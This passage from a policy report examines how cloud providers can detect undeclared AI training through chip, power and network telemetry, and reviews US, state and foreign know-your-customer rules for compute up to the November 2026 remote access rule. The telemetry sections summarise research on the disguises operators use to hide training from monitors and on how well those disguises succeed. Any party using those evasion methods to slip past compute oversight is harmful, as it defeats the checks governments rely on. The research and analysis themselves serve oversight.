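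### What a provider can measure

In addition to keeping billing records, a cloud provider can measure a whole cluster's power consumption and the network traffic between its machines. Inside each machine, it can measure how heavily the chips' processing cores are working and how quickly data moves in and out of memory. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers in 2023 and 2024 and found that providers often already collect such data to understand and optimise how customers use their services.

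The type of rental affects how much the provider can measure. Usually the provider's software runs underneath the customer's and can read the chips' internal counters. A "bare metal" customer controls all the software on the machine, so the provider may lose those readings. The provider still supplies the electricity and runs the network, so it can measure power use and network traffic.

Heim and colleagues argue that telemetry can reveal how much compute a customer used and what type of workload it ran. They rate measuring the compute as "feasible" and recognising large-scale training or inference as "likely feasible". They rate checking finer details, such as which data a model learned from, as "currently not possible" without seeing the customer's code or data. They made these judgements in 2024, before the most relevant experiments came out in 2026.

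Measuring the compute is the easier task, because telemetry can replace the provider's guess about what share of the chips' top speed the customer will reach. For Norvale's 4,000 H100s, a guess of 40% gave about 1.2 × 10^25 operations over 90 days. If the counters showed an average of 25%, the total would be 7.8 × 10^24, below the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

The provider looks for patterns in chip use and network traffic to recognise the type of workload. Heim and colleagues expected a leading training run in 2024 to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular exchanges of data between them and little traffic to the internet. A popular chatbot would probably exchange data with the internet constantly.

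### An early benchmark

In 2021, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues published *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, a collection of monitoring logs from a research computing system. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) turned part of it into a public test with 3,430 labelled AI jobs. Entrants received about 60 seconds of GPU data from each job, including chip use, memory and temperature. They trained a classifier on 80% of the jobs and tested it on the rest. The organisers released seven versions of the data, which took the minute from the start, the middle or a random point of each job.

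Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the MIT data distinguished jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, but they doubt that the result would carry over to a commercial cloud. Researchers had mostly run the labelled jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups and probably with more uniform software than real customers use. The users of a research system also had no reason to disguise their work. A 5% error rate might be too high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator.

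### Telling training from inference

During inference, data passes through the model once, in a "forward pass". Training adds a "backward pass", which calculates how each of the model's values should change, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as processing it during inference.

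Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary chip readings can distinguish training from other work. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. Their 1,404 runs covered nine models of Nvidia GPU and included 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 others, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. Their classifier recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work, and its overall accuracy was 98.2%. It also did well on GPU models left out of its training data.

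Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds inventing disguises, such as slowing the chips down, imitating cryptocurrency mining and mixing small amounts of training into inference, and retraining the classifier to detect them. The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had seen examples of, but only 43–87% of new disguises that the researchers designed using knowledge of how it worked. When disguises were spread over several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6% of each type. That is encouraging for a provider looking for large training runs, but the largest runs in the experiment used only eight GPUs.

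Rahman and Tajdari argue that disguised training still has to use energy for the backward pass. They are right, but a cloud provider does not know how much text the customer's model has processed, so it cannot simply check whether the energy per word is three times what inference would use.

A provider can usually trust these readings because the customer does not control the software that collects them. A company that owns its machines could forge the readings, which matters if a government extends the rules to developers that supply their own compute. An inspector could instead attach a meter outside the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks, and their classifier sorted the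 recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The update at the end of a training step was especially easy to recognise because the chip's activity drops briefly while it moves data through memory.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by 28–69%. They tested a classifier on each disguise after showing it only the other three. For three of the disguises, it still recognised at least 99% of the training. The fourth mixed inference with a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, and the classifier recognised 48–88% of that fine-tuning. A separate rule that looked for the brief drop in activity raised this to at least 98%. The experiment used a single chip, so it shows that the signal exists but not how well a provider could find it among thousands of chips.

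### Checking the work against a recording

An inspector that knows what the declared work looks like doesn't need examples of every way to hide other work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the supply current of an H200 GPU while it was idle or running inference, then set a monitor to flag anything that looked different. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

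One false alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate. But if each of Norvale's 4,000 chips had its own monitor with that rate, the provider would receive about 450 false alarms an hour, so it would have to combine readings from many chips before deciding that anything was wrong.

The method also depends heavily on the original recording. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. A dishonest operator could do more damage by training a model during the recording. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to the recordings that set the alarm level made the monitor completely miss one kind of hidden training. A provider would need a new recording whenever a customer changed its work, and a dishonest customer could corrupt each one.

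### Measuring a whole building's power

When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results, usually about once a second. Their power use falls during each exchange, so the whole data centre's consumption rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down. In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The power meter needs to take only two readings a second.

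The best disguise in the simulations varied the amount of work between exchanges. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but the program still detected 87% of the runs that used it within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In a small experiment with real training, the disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%.

Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and they built their own model of how much power inference uses. Some genuine inference might also set off the alarm, particularly "batch" work, in which a company processes many requests together with no user waiting. The method covers only training in which the chips work in step. Batteries between the meter and the chips could smooth out the rhythm in the power readings, and an operator might install them anyway to protect the electricity grid.

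Power is a much poorer guide to the amount of computation, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham explain in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). The energy an operation takes depends on the type of numbers, their values and the chip's settings. A dishonest operator can do its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The energy budget limits the hidden operations to

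[*D* × (*e*_high − *e*_low) + *S*] / *c*.

Here *D* is the number of declared operations, and *e*_high and *e*_low are the most and least energy each could use. *S* is the uncertainty in the energy used by everything else, such as cooling and idle chips, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, an inspector of Nvidia's A100 couldn't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity for the declared type of work. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. Extra checks, including re-running the declared work under the same conditions, reduced the figure to 5.9%. A cloud provider has less need for this calculation because it already knows how many chips the customer has and for how long.

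### When training consists mostly of inference

Reinforcement learning makes it harder to separate training from inference. The model generates several answers to each problem, a checker scores them, and the training software uses the scores to update the model. The updated model then generates new answers. Developers run this generation step, known as a rollout, on the same software they use to serve a finished model to customers.

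*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which generating answers took roughly 70%, 85% and more than 90% of the time in each training step. In the paper's own smaller tests, which included shorter answers, the shares were 49% and 58%. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, also reports that this stage takes most of the running time.

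A developer may even use separate machines for the two parts. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster of H200s with a small group of machines for updating the model and a larger group for generating answers. Suppose a developer uses 200 chips for updates and 800 for answers, and disguises nothing. A classifier that correctly identified what each chip was doing would still label 80% of them as running inference, although all 1,000 were helping to train a model.

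The provider would have a better chance of recognising reinforcement learning if it looked at the whole cluster. During this kind of training, the machines that update the model have to keep sending new versions to the machines that generate answers, and the answers go back for training instead of out to users. That traffic might reveal the training, but experiments on single chips or eight-GPU machines provide little evidence about how reliably a provider could recognise it.

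*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may become too unreliable to base rules on. A customer's total compute would then be a more reliable measure, because a provider can calculate it without determining which machines are training. However, it would also include the compute used to run large chatbot services.

### Hardware that hides the work

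Confidential computing lets a customer keep its code and data secret even from the company that owns the machine. It uses a protected area in the processor called a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's H100 has one, as do data-centre processors from AMD and Intel.

This protection hides the content of the work but not its scale. The provider still has its billing records and can measure the chips' power draw and the amount and timing of traffic on its network. Depending on how the hardware is set up, the provider may lose some of the chips' internal readings and have to rely more on power and network measurements.

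The same hardware could help a customer prove that it is following the rules. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could show that it ran a particular safety test, or that it didn't train on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. This could help with a rule about biological training data, because a provider cannot check compliance when it grants the compute. In 2024, however, developers had not fully validated these methods in commercial use. Proof about one protected job would not cover other jobs that the customer ran elsewhere.

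### A thousand false alarms

Rare cases are as much of a problem for telemetry as for predictions from past use. Suppose cloud providers run 100,000 large jobs in a year, and 20 are of concern because the customer has declared inference but is secretly training a large model. A classifier catches 95% of the 20 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,980. The result is

20 × 0.95 = 19 true alarms and 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

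Fewer than 2% of the alarms are correct, and the classifier still misses one of the 20 jobs. The table shows the same calculation with error rates from two of the experiments.

| Error rates | Jobs of concern caught | Other jobs wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 95% | 1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, chip readings | 98.9% | 3.06% | 20 | 3,059 | 0.6% |
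| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated building power over a day, best disguise | 87% | 0.1% | 17 | 100 | 15% |

The false-alarm rate matters far more here than the detection rate. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier would find slightly more of the 20 jobs than the hypothetical one but produce three times as many false alarms. Its 98.2% accuracy was measured on a dataset in which more than 60% of the runs were training, so that figure is a poor guide to how it would perform in a search for 20 jobs in 100,000.

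The example also depends on customers' declarations. Without them, even a perfect classifier would flag every honest developer that trained a model.

A provider could require two tests to agree before acting. If each test wrongly flagged 1% of jobs and their mistakes were unrelated, about 10 false alarms would remain, and the tests would still catch 18 of the 20 jobs of concern. But the mistakes probably would be related, because a batch inference job with a regular rhythm could look like training to several methods that measure power use. Collecting data for longer reduces random errors, but it doesn't prevent false alarms from a legitimate workload that always resembles training.

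### Following up an alarm

With so many false alarms, a provider shouldn't cut off a customer because of an alarm alone. It would first look for an ordinary explanation, such as a software update, a fault in a chip or a change of plan that the customer forgot to declare. If the pattern continued, the provider could ask the customer to explain it, much as a bank asks about an unusual payment. If each alarm took two working days to investigate, the 1,019 alarms in the invented example would occupy about nine people for a year.

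An inspector could check a customer's claim to be running inference by choosing some of its past requests at random and running them again. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that modern inference software produces the same result, down to the last bit, when someone repeats the work with the same key settings. Matching results would confirm that the declared inference took place, but not that the machine did nothing else.

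Inspectors would need access to the model and the inputs, which cloud providers normally do not have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a way to limit that access. Inspectors would examine the code and record the chips' activity while the model worked on harmless data. Later, they would accept workloads with the same pattern of activity without seeing the sensitive data. They would need to examine the code again whenever a new type of workload had a different pattern.

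*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) places workload classification alongside inspections, cameras in data centres and information from suppliers. That combination makes sense for a treaty between rival countries, which would have a strong reason to check each other's largest sites, but it would be far too much for every puzzling job in a commercial cloud. A provider would need to limit detailed follow-up to its largest customers, and some of them would still object to the loss of privacy.

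### What still depends on the original check

Measurement is most useful when a customer changes its work after receiving the chips. If Norvale had declared inference and then started training in the fifth week, a check at the time of the order couldn't have revealed the change, but telemetry might have. The provider might also find out early enough to stop most of the training. After one day, a 90-day run has used only about 1% of its compute. If the run continued during a two-week investigation, that share would rise to about 16%.

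Telemetry can't show who owns Norvale or whether it has rented more chips from another provider. It also shows almost nothing about the subject of the work. As *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes, a model answering questions about sports produces much the same chip activity as one answering questions about cybersecurity. The provider could confirm that Norvale was training a language model and estimate how much compute it had used, without learning whether the model was really for insurers.

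## What did governments require before November 2026?

Before November 2026, very few laws required cloud providers to find out who was renting their AI chips or why. The United States came closest between 2021 and 2024, when two presidents ordered checks on cloud customers and the Commerce Department drafted detailed regulations, but most of these requirements never took effect.

### The 2021 order on foreign cloud customers

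President Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, to address hacking rather than AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) describes how foreign hackers rented American servers, used them to steal data or attack infrastructure, and moved to new servers before investigators could trace them. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not know their customers' identities.

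The order told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. It also allowed the department to restrict some foreigners' access. But providers had no new duty until the department issued a regulation. In September 2021 the department published an advance notice, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which invited suggestions on how to carry out the order. It received 21 comments and published no draft regulation for more than two years.

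### The 2023 order on AI

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended this unfinished plan to AI. It told the Commerce Department to propose two more duties for American cloud providers: reporting any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks, and making sure that their foreign resellers verified customers' identities. The White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023) records that Biden reported the order to Congress under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the 2021 order, which gives the president powers against threats from abroad.

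Another part of the order, which also applied to Americans, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. This part required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, and owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and total computing power. The threshold for a cluster was 10^20 operations a second in a single data centre with fast networking, which is about 101,000 H100s at their top 16-bit speed. Running at 40% of that speed, such a cluster would take 29 days to reach 10^26 operations.

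A cloud provider with a cluster that large had to report the cluster but not the customers using it. The White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had begun to require reports on both training runs and clusters. So for about a year, the US government collected information about the largest of each, regardless of who owned them.

### The January 2024 proposal: identifying customers

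The Commerce Department published its draft cloud regulation in the same month. It would have required every American company that rented out computing infrastructure to have a written "customer identification program". The draft covered free trials, small virtual servers and whole machines, so a foreigner renting one server for a website would have faced an identity check, as would one renting 10,000 AI chips. The official text does not limit the check to customers who planned to train large models, although the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin described it that way.

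The provider would first have to work out whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were American. If any of them were foreign, it would collect:

- names and addresses, and the places where the customer would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with the date and time of each visit.

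The provider would have to verify foreign customers' identities before opening their accounts, using documents, other evidence or both. It could design its own procedures as long as they gave it a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It would have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not verify the customer. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. Each year, it would have to certify to the Commerce Department that its program met the rules.

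The list is shorter than Egan and Heim's. The department left out national identity numbers because it thought checking them would be unnecessary and too burdensome. The list also doesn't include the customer's purpose. The department designed the check to help investigators find a hacker after an attack, and a name and a payment record are more useful for that than a statement of what the customer intends to do.

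Norvale, the invented company with a Delaware registration and a Singapore parent, would have been a difficult case. A company formed under American law counted as a US person, but the provider also had to consider its beneficial owners. The draft used much the same test as the Treasury, a 25% stake or "substantial control", and none of the five funds behind Norvale holds 25%. If Norvale's managers lived in the United States, they would count as US persons too, because the definition included anyone located in the country. The provider might then conclude that the regulation did not apply to Norvale, unless it discovered that someone abroad was really in charge. Norvale's case therefore depended on the meaning of "substantial control", which the department had not settled and asked the public to help define.

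A provider could also apply for an exemption from the identification program. It would have to set up an approved program for detecting and stopping abuse, with warning signs suited to its business. A senior manager or the board would have to be in charge of that program. Cooperating with police investigations and joining other providers in sharing data about abuse would help its application.

### Resellers, training reports and bans

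The draft would have given American resellers the same duties as other providers. Foreign resellers were harder to reach, so the department would have made American providers responsible for them. A provider could have sold to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification program, and would have had to give the department a copy of that program within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. Resellers, who have the customers' names, would have checked identities, but the owner of the chips would still have depended on them to do so honestly.

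Providers would also have had 15 days to report any transaction that they knew could result in a foreign person training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The draft defined "knowledge" to include being aware of a high probability and deliberately avoiding the facts, so a provider that rented 50,000 networked chips to a foreign AI company would have struggled to claim that it didn't know what they were for.

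The Bureau of Industry and Security gave examples of transactions that a provider would have to report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits, which it has reason to believe the developer will use for a large model. In another, a model looks too limited to report at first, but changes during training bring it within the rule. In a third, an American company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines in someone else's building, and the company has to report it, not the building's owner.

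Each report would have included the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates and the model of chip. It would also have described how the developer protected its trained model from theft, and any unauthorised access to its models in the past four years. A provider would have had to ask the customer for much of this. The draft did not require safety test results, and it left the size of a reportable model to a later rule.

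The power to bar customers was the most drastic part of the draft. The Secretary of Commerce could have told providers to refuse or restrict accounts for a foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for cyberattacks, or for customers in a country from which many such people operated. The Secretary would first have had to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. A ban would have lasted up to a year unless the Secretary renewed it. The draft rules gave providers at least 180 days to comply, although their introduction mentions 30. Norvale could have finished two 90-day training runs in 180 days, so the power was better suited to stopping persistent hackers than a particular model.

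### What became of the proposal

Gilbert + Tobin expected the regulation to take effect later in 2024, largely unchanged. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but advised the department to delay the training reports until allies had adopted similar rules. The department finalized neither requirement before Biden left office. In March 2025, AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the regulation as a proposal in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, and there is no sign that the department has finalized it since.

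Part of its legal basis has also gone. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 AI order, including its instructions on training reports and foreign resellers' identity checks. Trump's 2021 order appears to remain in force. When he renewed the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in a notice in the Federal Register (2026), he listed the 2021 order among the measures taken and mentioned only the 2023 order as revoked. The Commerce Department could therefore probably still finalize the identity checks and the power to bar customers, but it would need another legal basis for requiring reports on AI training.

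### The September 2024 proposal on models and clusters

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports from American companies routine. Companies would have had to notify it every quarter if they were training a model using more than 10^26 operations, had acquired a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then have sent them questions about safety tests and how they protected their models, and they would have had 30 days to answer.

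A cloud provider would again have had to report its own clusters, but not identify anyone who rented them. But the department would have received both the developer's report of a training run and the provider's report of a cluster, so it could have noticed a very large cluster with no declared training run. Microsoft had suggested roughly this comparison in 2023. The proposal had not become final when Trump revoked the order behind it, and the regular reports from American developers and cluster owners ended with the order.

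### Export controls in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration turned to export controls instead. In May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published guidance on chips used to train AI, warning that existing rules might require a licence for some training services as well as for shipments of chips. An American cloud provider might need a licence if it knew that it was helping to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction for a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Someone selling chips to a foreign cloud provider might need one in the same circumstances.

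The guidance took effect immediately because it interpreted rules already in force. It applied only if a provider knew both who the model was for and that it had a military or weapons use, but an order for chips does not show whether the model has such a use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) was much more specific about cloud customers. Before the revision, the Bureau presumed it would refuse licences to export Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. From 15 January 2026, it considered applications case by case if the exporter met a list of conditions. The policy covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory speed. One condition limits the combined TPP of a product's shipments to China and Macau to half the combined TPP of that product's shipments to American customers.

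Several conditions concern people who would use the chips remotely. The exporter must obtain a description of the buyer's KYC procedures and give it to the Bureau. These procedures must keep out military and military-intelligence users, weapons programmes and organisations on the Entity List. The exporter must also list every intended remote user that is in China, Macau, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Belarus or Venezuela, or has an ultimate parent company based there. There is no minimum size. A typical Chinese cloud company has nearly all its customers in China, so the list would include almost everyone expected to rent the chips.

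If the buyer rents out the chips, the conditions also apply to the models trained on them. The exporter must verify that the buyer will not transfer a trained model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless the Bureau agrees. The buyer also must not give a prohibited user remote access to the model. These conditions are unusually broad, because most plans for cloud checks don't cover a finished model that a customer copies elsewhere. They are also very hard to enforce, because a model is a file and the data centre is in China. The Bureau promises to check exporters' statements routinely, but its main power over a Chinese buyer is to refuse the next licence.

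These duties apply only to companies that want the chips under this policy. The Bureau still presumes it will refuse licences for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so the January policy did not create a general KYC rule for Chinese-owned clouds abroad.

The administration also considered a much broader rule that would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March 2026, and an official described it as preliminary.

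### Bills in Congress

Export controls were written for things that cross borders, but a chip rented through the cloud stays where it is. The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the House passed would extend the 2018 law behind US export controls to remote access. Foreign entities would then need a licence to use controlled technology through a cloud service, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

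The House has passed the bill twice. It approved the first version by voice vote in September 2024, according to Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 8152*, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. Two Republican and two Democratic senators then introduced a *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in the Senate. The House approved its second version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. That bill was still with the Senate's banking committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood*. The Commerce Department issued its own remote access rule that November.

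A newer bill would require less of providers. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, introduced the Cloud Security Act on 26 June 2026. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Voluntary reporting could help a provider that already suspects misuse, but the bill would not require providers to look for it.

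### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to requiring safety checks on all large cloud customers when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. Most of the bill concerned developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, but one section concerned operators of computing clusters and used the federal order's threshold of 10^20 operations a second.

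Whenever a customer used enough compute to train a model the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

- identify the customer and record its payment details and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- repeat the check each time the customer used that much compute again
- keep records for seven years and show them to the state's attorney general on request
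- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties applied regardless of the customer's nationality. They combined identity, purpose and the ability to cut off compute, a combination that Egan and Heim had proposed a year earlier for the whole country. Norvale's order would have been a borderline case. It was too small to train a new model above 10^26 operations, but the bill had a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that it already covered. Norvale's chips would pass that threshold at full speed but not at a realistic speed, so whether the operator had to ask any questions would have depended on how the operations were counted.

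Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The cluster section used the same thresholds, so his objection to them applied there too, but he did not specifically criticise checks on cloud customers.

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It kept SB 1047's plan for a public computing cluster, called CalCompute, but dropped that bill's duties on companies that rent out clusters. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also regulates developers but not their cloud providers.

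### The EU, the UK and China

The European Union has no KYC duty for compute providers. The AI Act puts its duties on the developer, which has to document the compute it used for training and report its largest models. The company that rented out the chips does not have to identify the developer, ask about its plans or report a large order. The NIS2 Directive requires cloud companies to manage cybersecurity risks and report serious incidents, and EU law also requires larger data centres to report their energy use. These reports could help a regulator find a big data centre, but they would not show who was training a model there.

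The United Kingdom has no such duty either. Its 2018 network security regulations require cloud companies to protect their systems and report major disruptions. A bill introduced in November 2025 would extend similar duties to large data centres. Both measures are meant to keep services running and don't address what customers do with AI chips.

Since December 2022, Article 21 of China's law against telecom and online fraud has required companies that provide cloud services or server hosting to obtain a customer's real identity before providing the service, and to refuse anyone who does not give it. The law applies to Chinese and foreign customers and has no compute threshold. In those respects it is broader than anything the US government proposed. But it does not require providers to ask about AI or report training runs. China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to companies that offer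 AI services to the public, not to those that rent them chips.

### Checks on foreigners and checks on everyone

| US measure | What a compute provider had to do | Whom it covered | Position before the November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 order | Nothing until the Commerce Department made a regulation | Foreign customers | Order in place, regulation never completed |
| 2023 order, cluster reports | Report its own very large clusters | All owners of such clusters | Applied from January 2024 until January 2025 |
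| January 2024 proposal | Identify customers, report large training runs, supervise resellers, apply bans | Foreign customers | Never completed |
| September 2024 proposal | Report very large clusters every quarter | All US owners of such clusters | Never completed |
| SB 1047 | Identify large customers, ask their purpose, be able to shut them down | All customers above the threshold | Vetoed |
| May 2025 guidance | Possibly seek a licence for known military-intelligence or weapons work | Companies based in China and other embargoed countries | In effect |
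| January 2026 licence policy | Screen and list remote users, control trained models | Remote users of certain chips exported to China and Macau | In effect |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on later licence rules | Foreign users | Passed by the House, in a Senate committee in August 2026 |

By the autumn of 2026, only security controls on foreigners were still in effect. The measures meant to oversee everyone for safety had lapsed, stalled or been vetoed. The training reports in the January 2024 proposal combined features of both types. They would have covered large models with dangerous abilities, as a safety rule would, but not an identical model that an American company trained for itself on the same machines.

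There is a reasonable case for starting with foreign customers. American authorities can question a developer in California themselves, but they may need another government's help to question one abroad, so the provider's records matter more for foreign customers. The case is weaker when the danger comes from the model itself, because an accident with a powerful model could be just as serious if its developer were American. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on rented compute, are both American. Even a rule limited to foreigners subjects Americans to some checks, because the provider has to ask every customer enough to find out who is foreign.

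The law also makes export controls easier to issue. The 2021 order required the Commerce Department to propose its cloud regulation and invite comments, and the department never got beyond that stage. Export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to invite comments before they take effect, so the Bureau could put the January 2026 policy into force on the day it was published.

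## What does the US remote access rule of November 2026 do?

The Commerce Department's remote access rule, another use of US export law, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires data centres abroad to get a licence before supplying large amounts of American computing power to certain companies, mainly Chinese ones. The department had long held that renting out a chip is not exporting it, so the rule covers the chips and their use rather than the rental.

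### Why renting was not exporting

In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security said in an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to its export regulations. It confirmed this view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A customer abroad who sends data to a machine and gets back the results has not received the machine. Similarly, the Bureau let foreigners use a program on an American server without a licence, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, software key or controlled technology.

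The distinction became much more important after October 2022, when the United States began to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China, because Chinese companies could still rent the chips they could not buy. Michael Lawler, the Republican congressman who introduced the Remote Access Security Act in the House, told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

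The Commerce Department created an "end-use control", a licence requirement that depends on what will happen to a product after delivery. The rule does not regulate remote access itself, as Lawler's bill would. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not overturn it.

### When a company needs a licence

The control is in a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. It covers exports of chips from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which change the chips' user or use within one foreign country. A company needs a licence for any of these transactions if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre that gives covered companies more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s.

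The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in "Country Group D:5", the US list of countries under an arms embargo. The list has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Hong Kong counts as part of China.

The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the ownership chain. The rule therefore covers a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, even if all the subsidiary's staff and customers are Malaysian. Read literally, the rule also covers the Shanghai subsidiary of a German carmaker, because the subsidiary has its own headquarters in China. It probably does not cover a German company with a small Chinese investor.

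This test applies whether or not the US government has listed the customer or its parent. The Bureau's separate plan to extend its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). For now, a listed company's subsidiary may avoid its parent's restrictions but still need a licensed provider to rent 1,000 H100s.

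"Knowledge" has much the same broad meaning as in the department's 2024 draft on cloud customers, so deliberately avoiding the facts is no defence. A supplier that ships 10,000 chips to a data centre built for a Chinese tenant cannot claim ignorance just because nobody has signed the lease yet. But the test applies at the time of the transaction, when a supplier may genuinely not know who will rent chips in a new building with no announced customers.

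The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters to conduct "robust due diligence" on their customers. They must check for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries, a wider search than locating the parent company's headquarters. A minority owner in one of those countries might not trigger a licence requirement, but it would give the provider a reason to ask who runs the company.

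The rule covers "direct or indirect access", so Chinese companies can't easily avoid it by going through a reseller. A data centre that leases its chips to a Singaporean reseller needs to know whether the reseller's customers are Chinese. The rule also covers computing power provided "to or for" a company, and "for" could include computing power used by a contractor to train a model on a Chinese company's behalf.

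According to Morrison Foerster, the control applies to advanced AI chips, the machines that contain them, and related software and technology, but not to high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. Export regulations normally exempt foreign-made products with a small share of American parts, but the new section does not, so a server built in Taiwan around covered American chips needs a licence, as the chips do. The United States also still claims authority over advanced chips made abroad with American technology. Without that claim the rule would cover far fewer chips, since TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan.

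The rule uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because of an executive order called *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The new term does not limit the rule to machines that are more intelligent than people.

The Bureau will decide on applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on selling chips to Chinese companies' own data centres outside China, where it presumes refusal. In principle, then, a Chinese company has a better chance of renting 1,000 chips in Malaysia, from a provider that can still cut off its access, than of buying them for its own data centre there.

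### Chips that are already abroad

The Bureau also applies the rule to later changes in use, so that it covers chips already in foreign data centres. If an overseas data centre starts to provide more than the threshold to covered companies, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer needs a licence, even if the chips stay in the same racks and the operator had no part in the original export. A provider may therefore need American approval to give a customer more machines.

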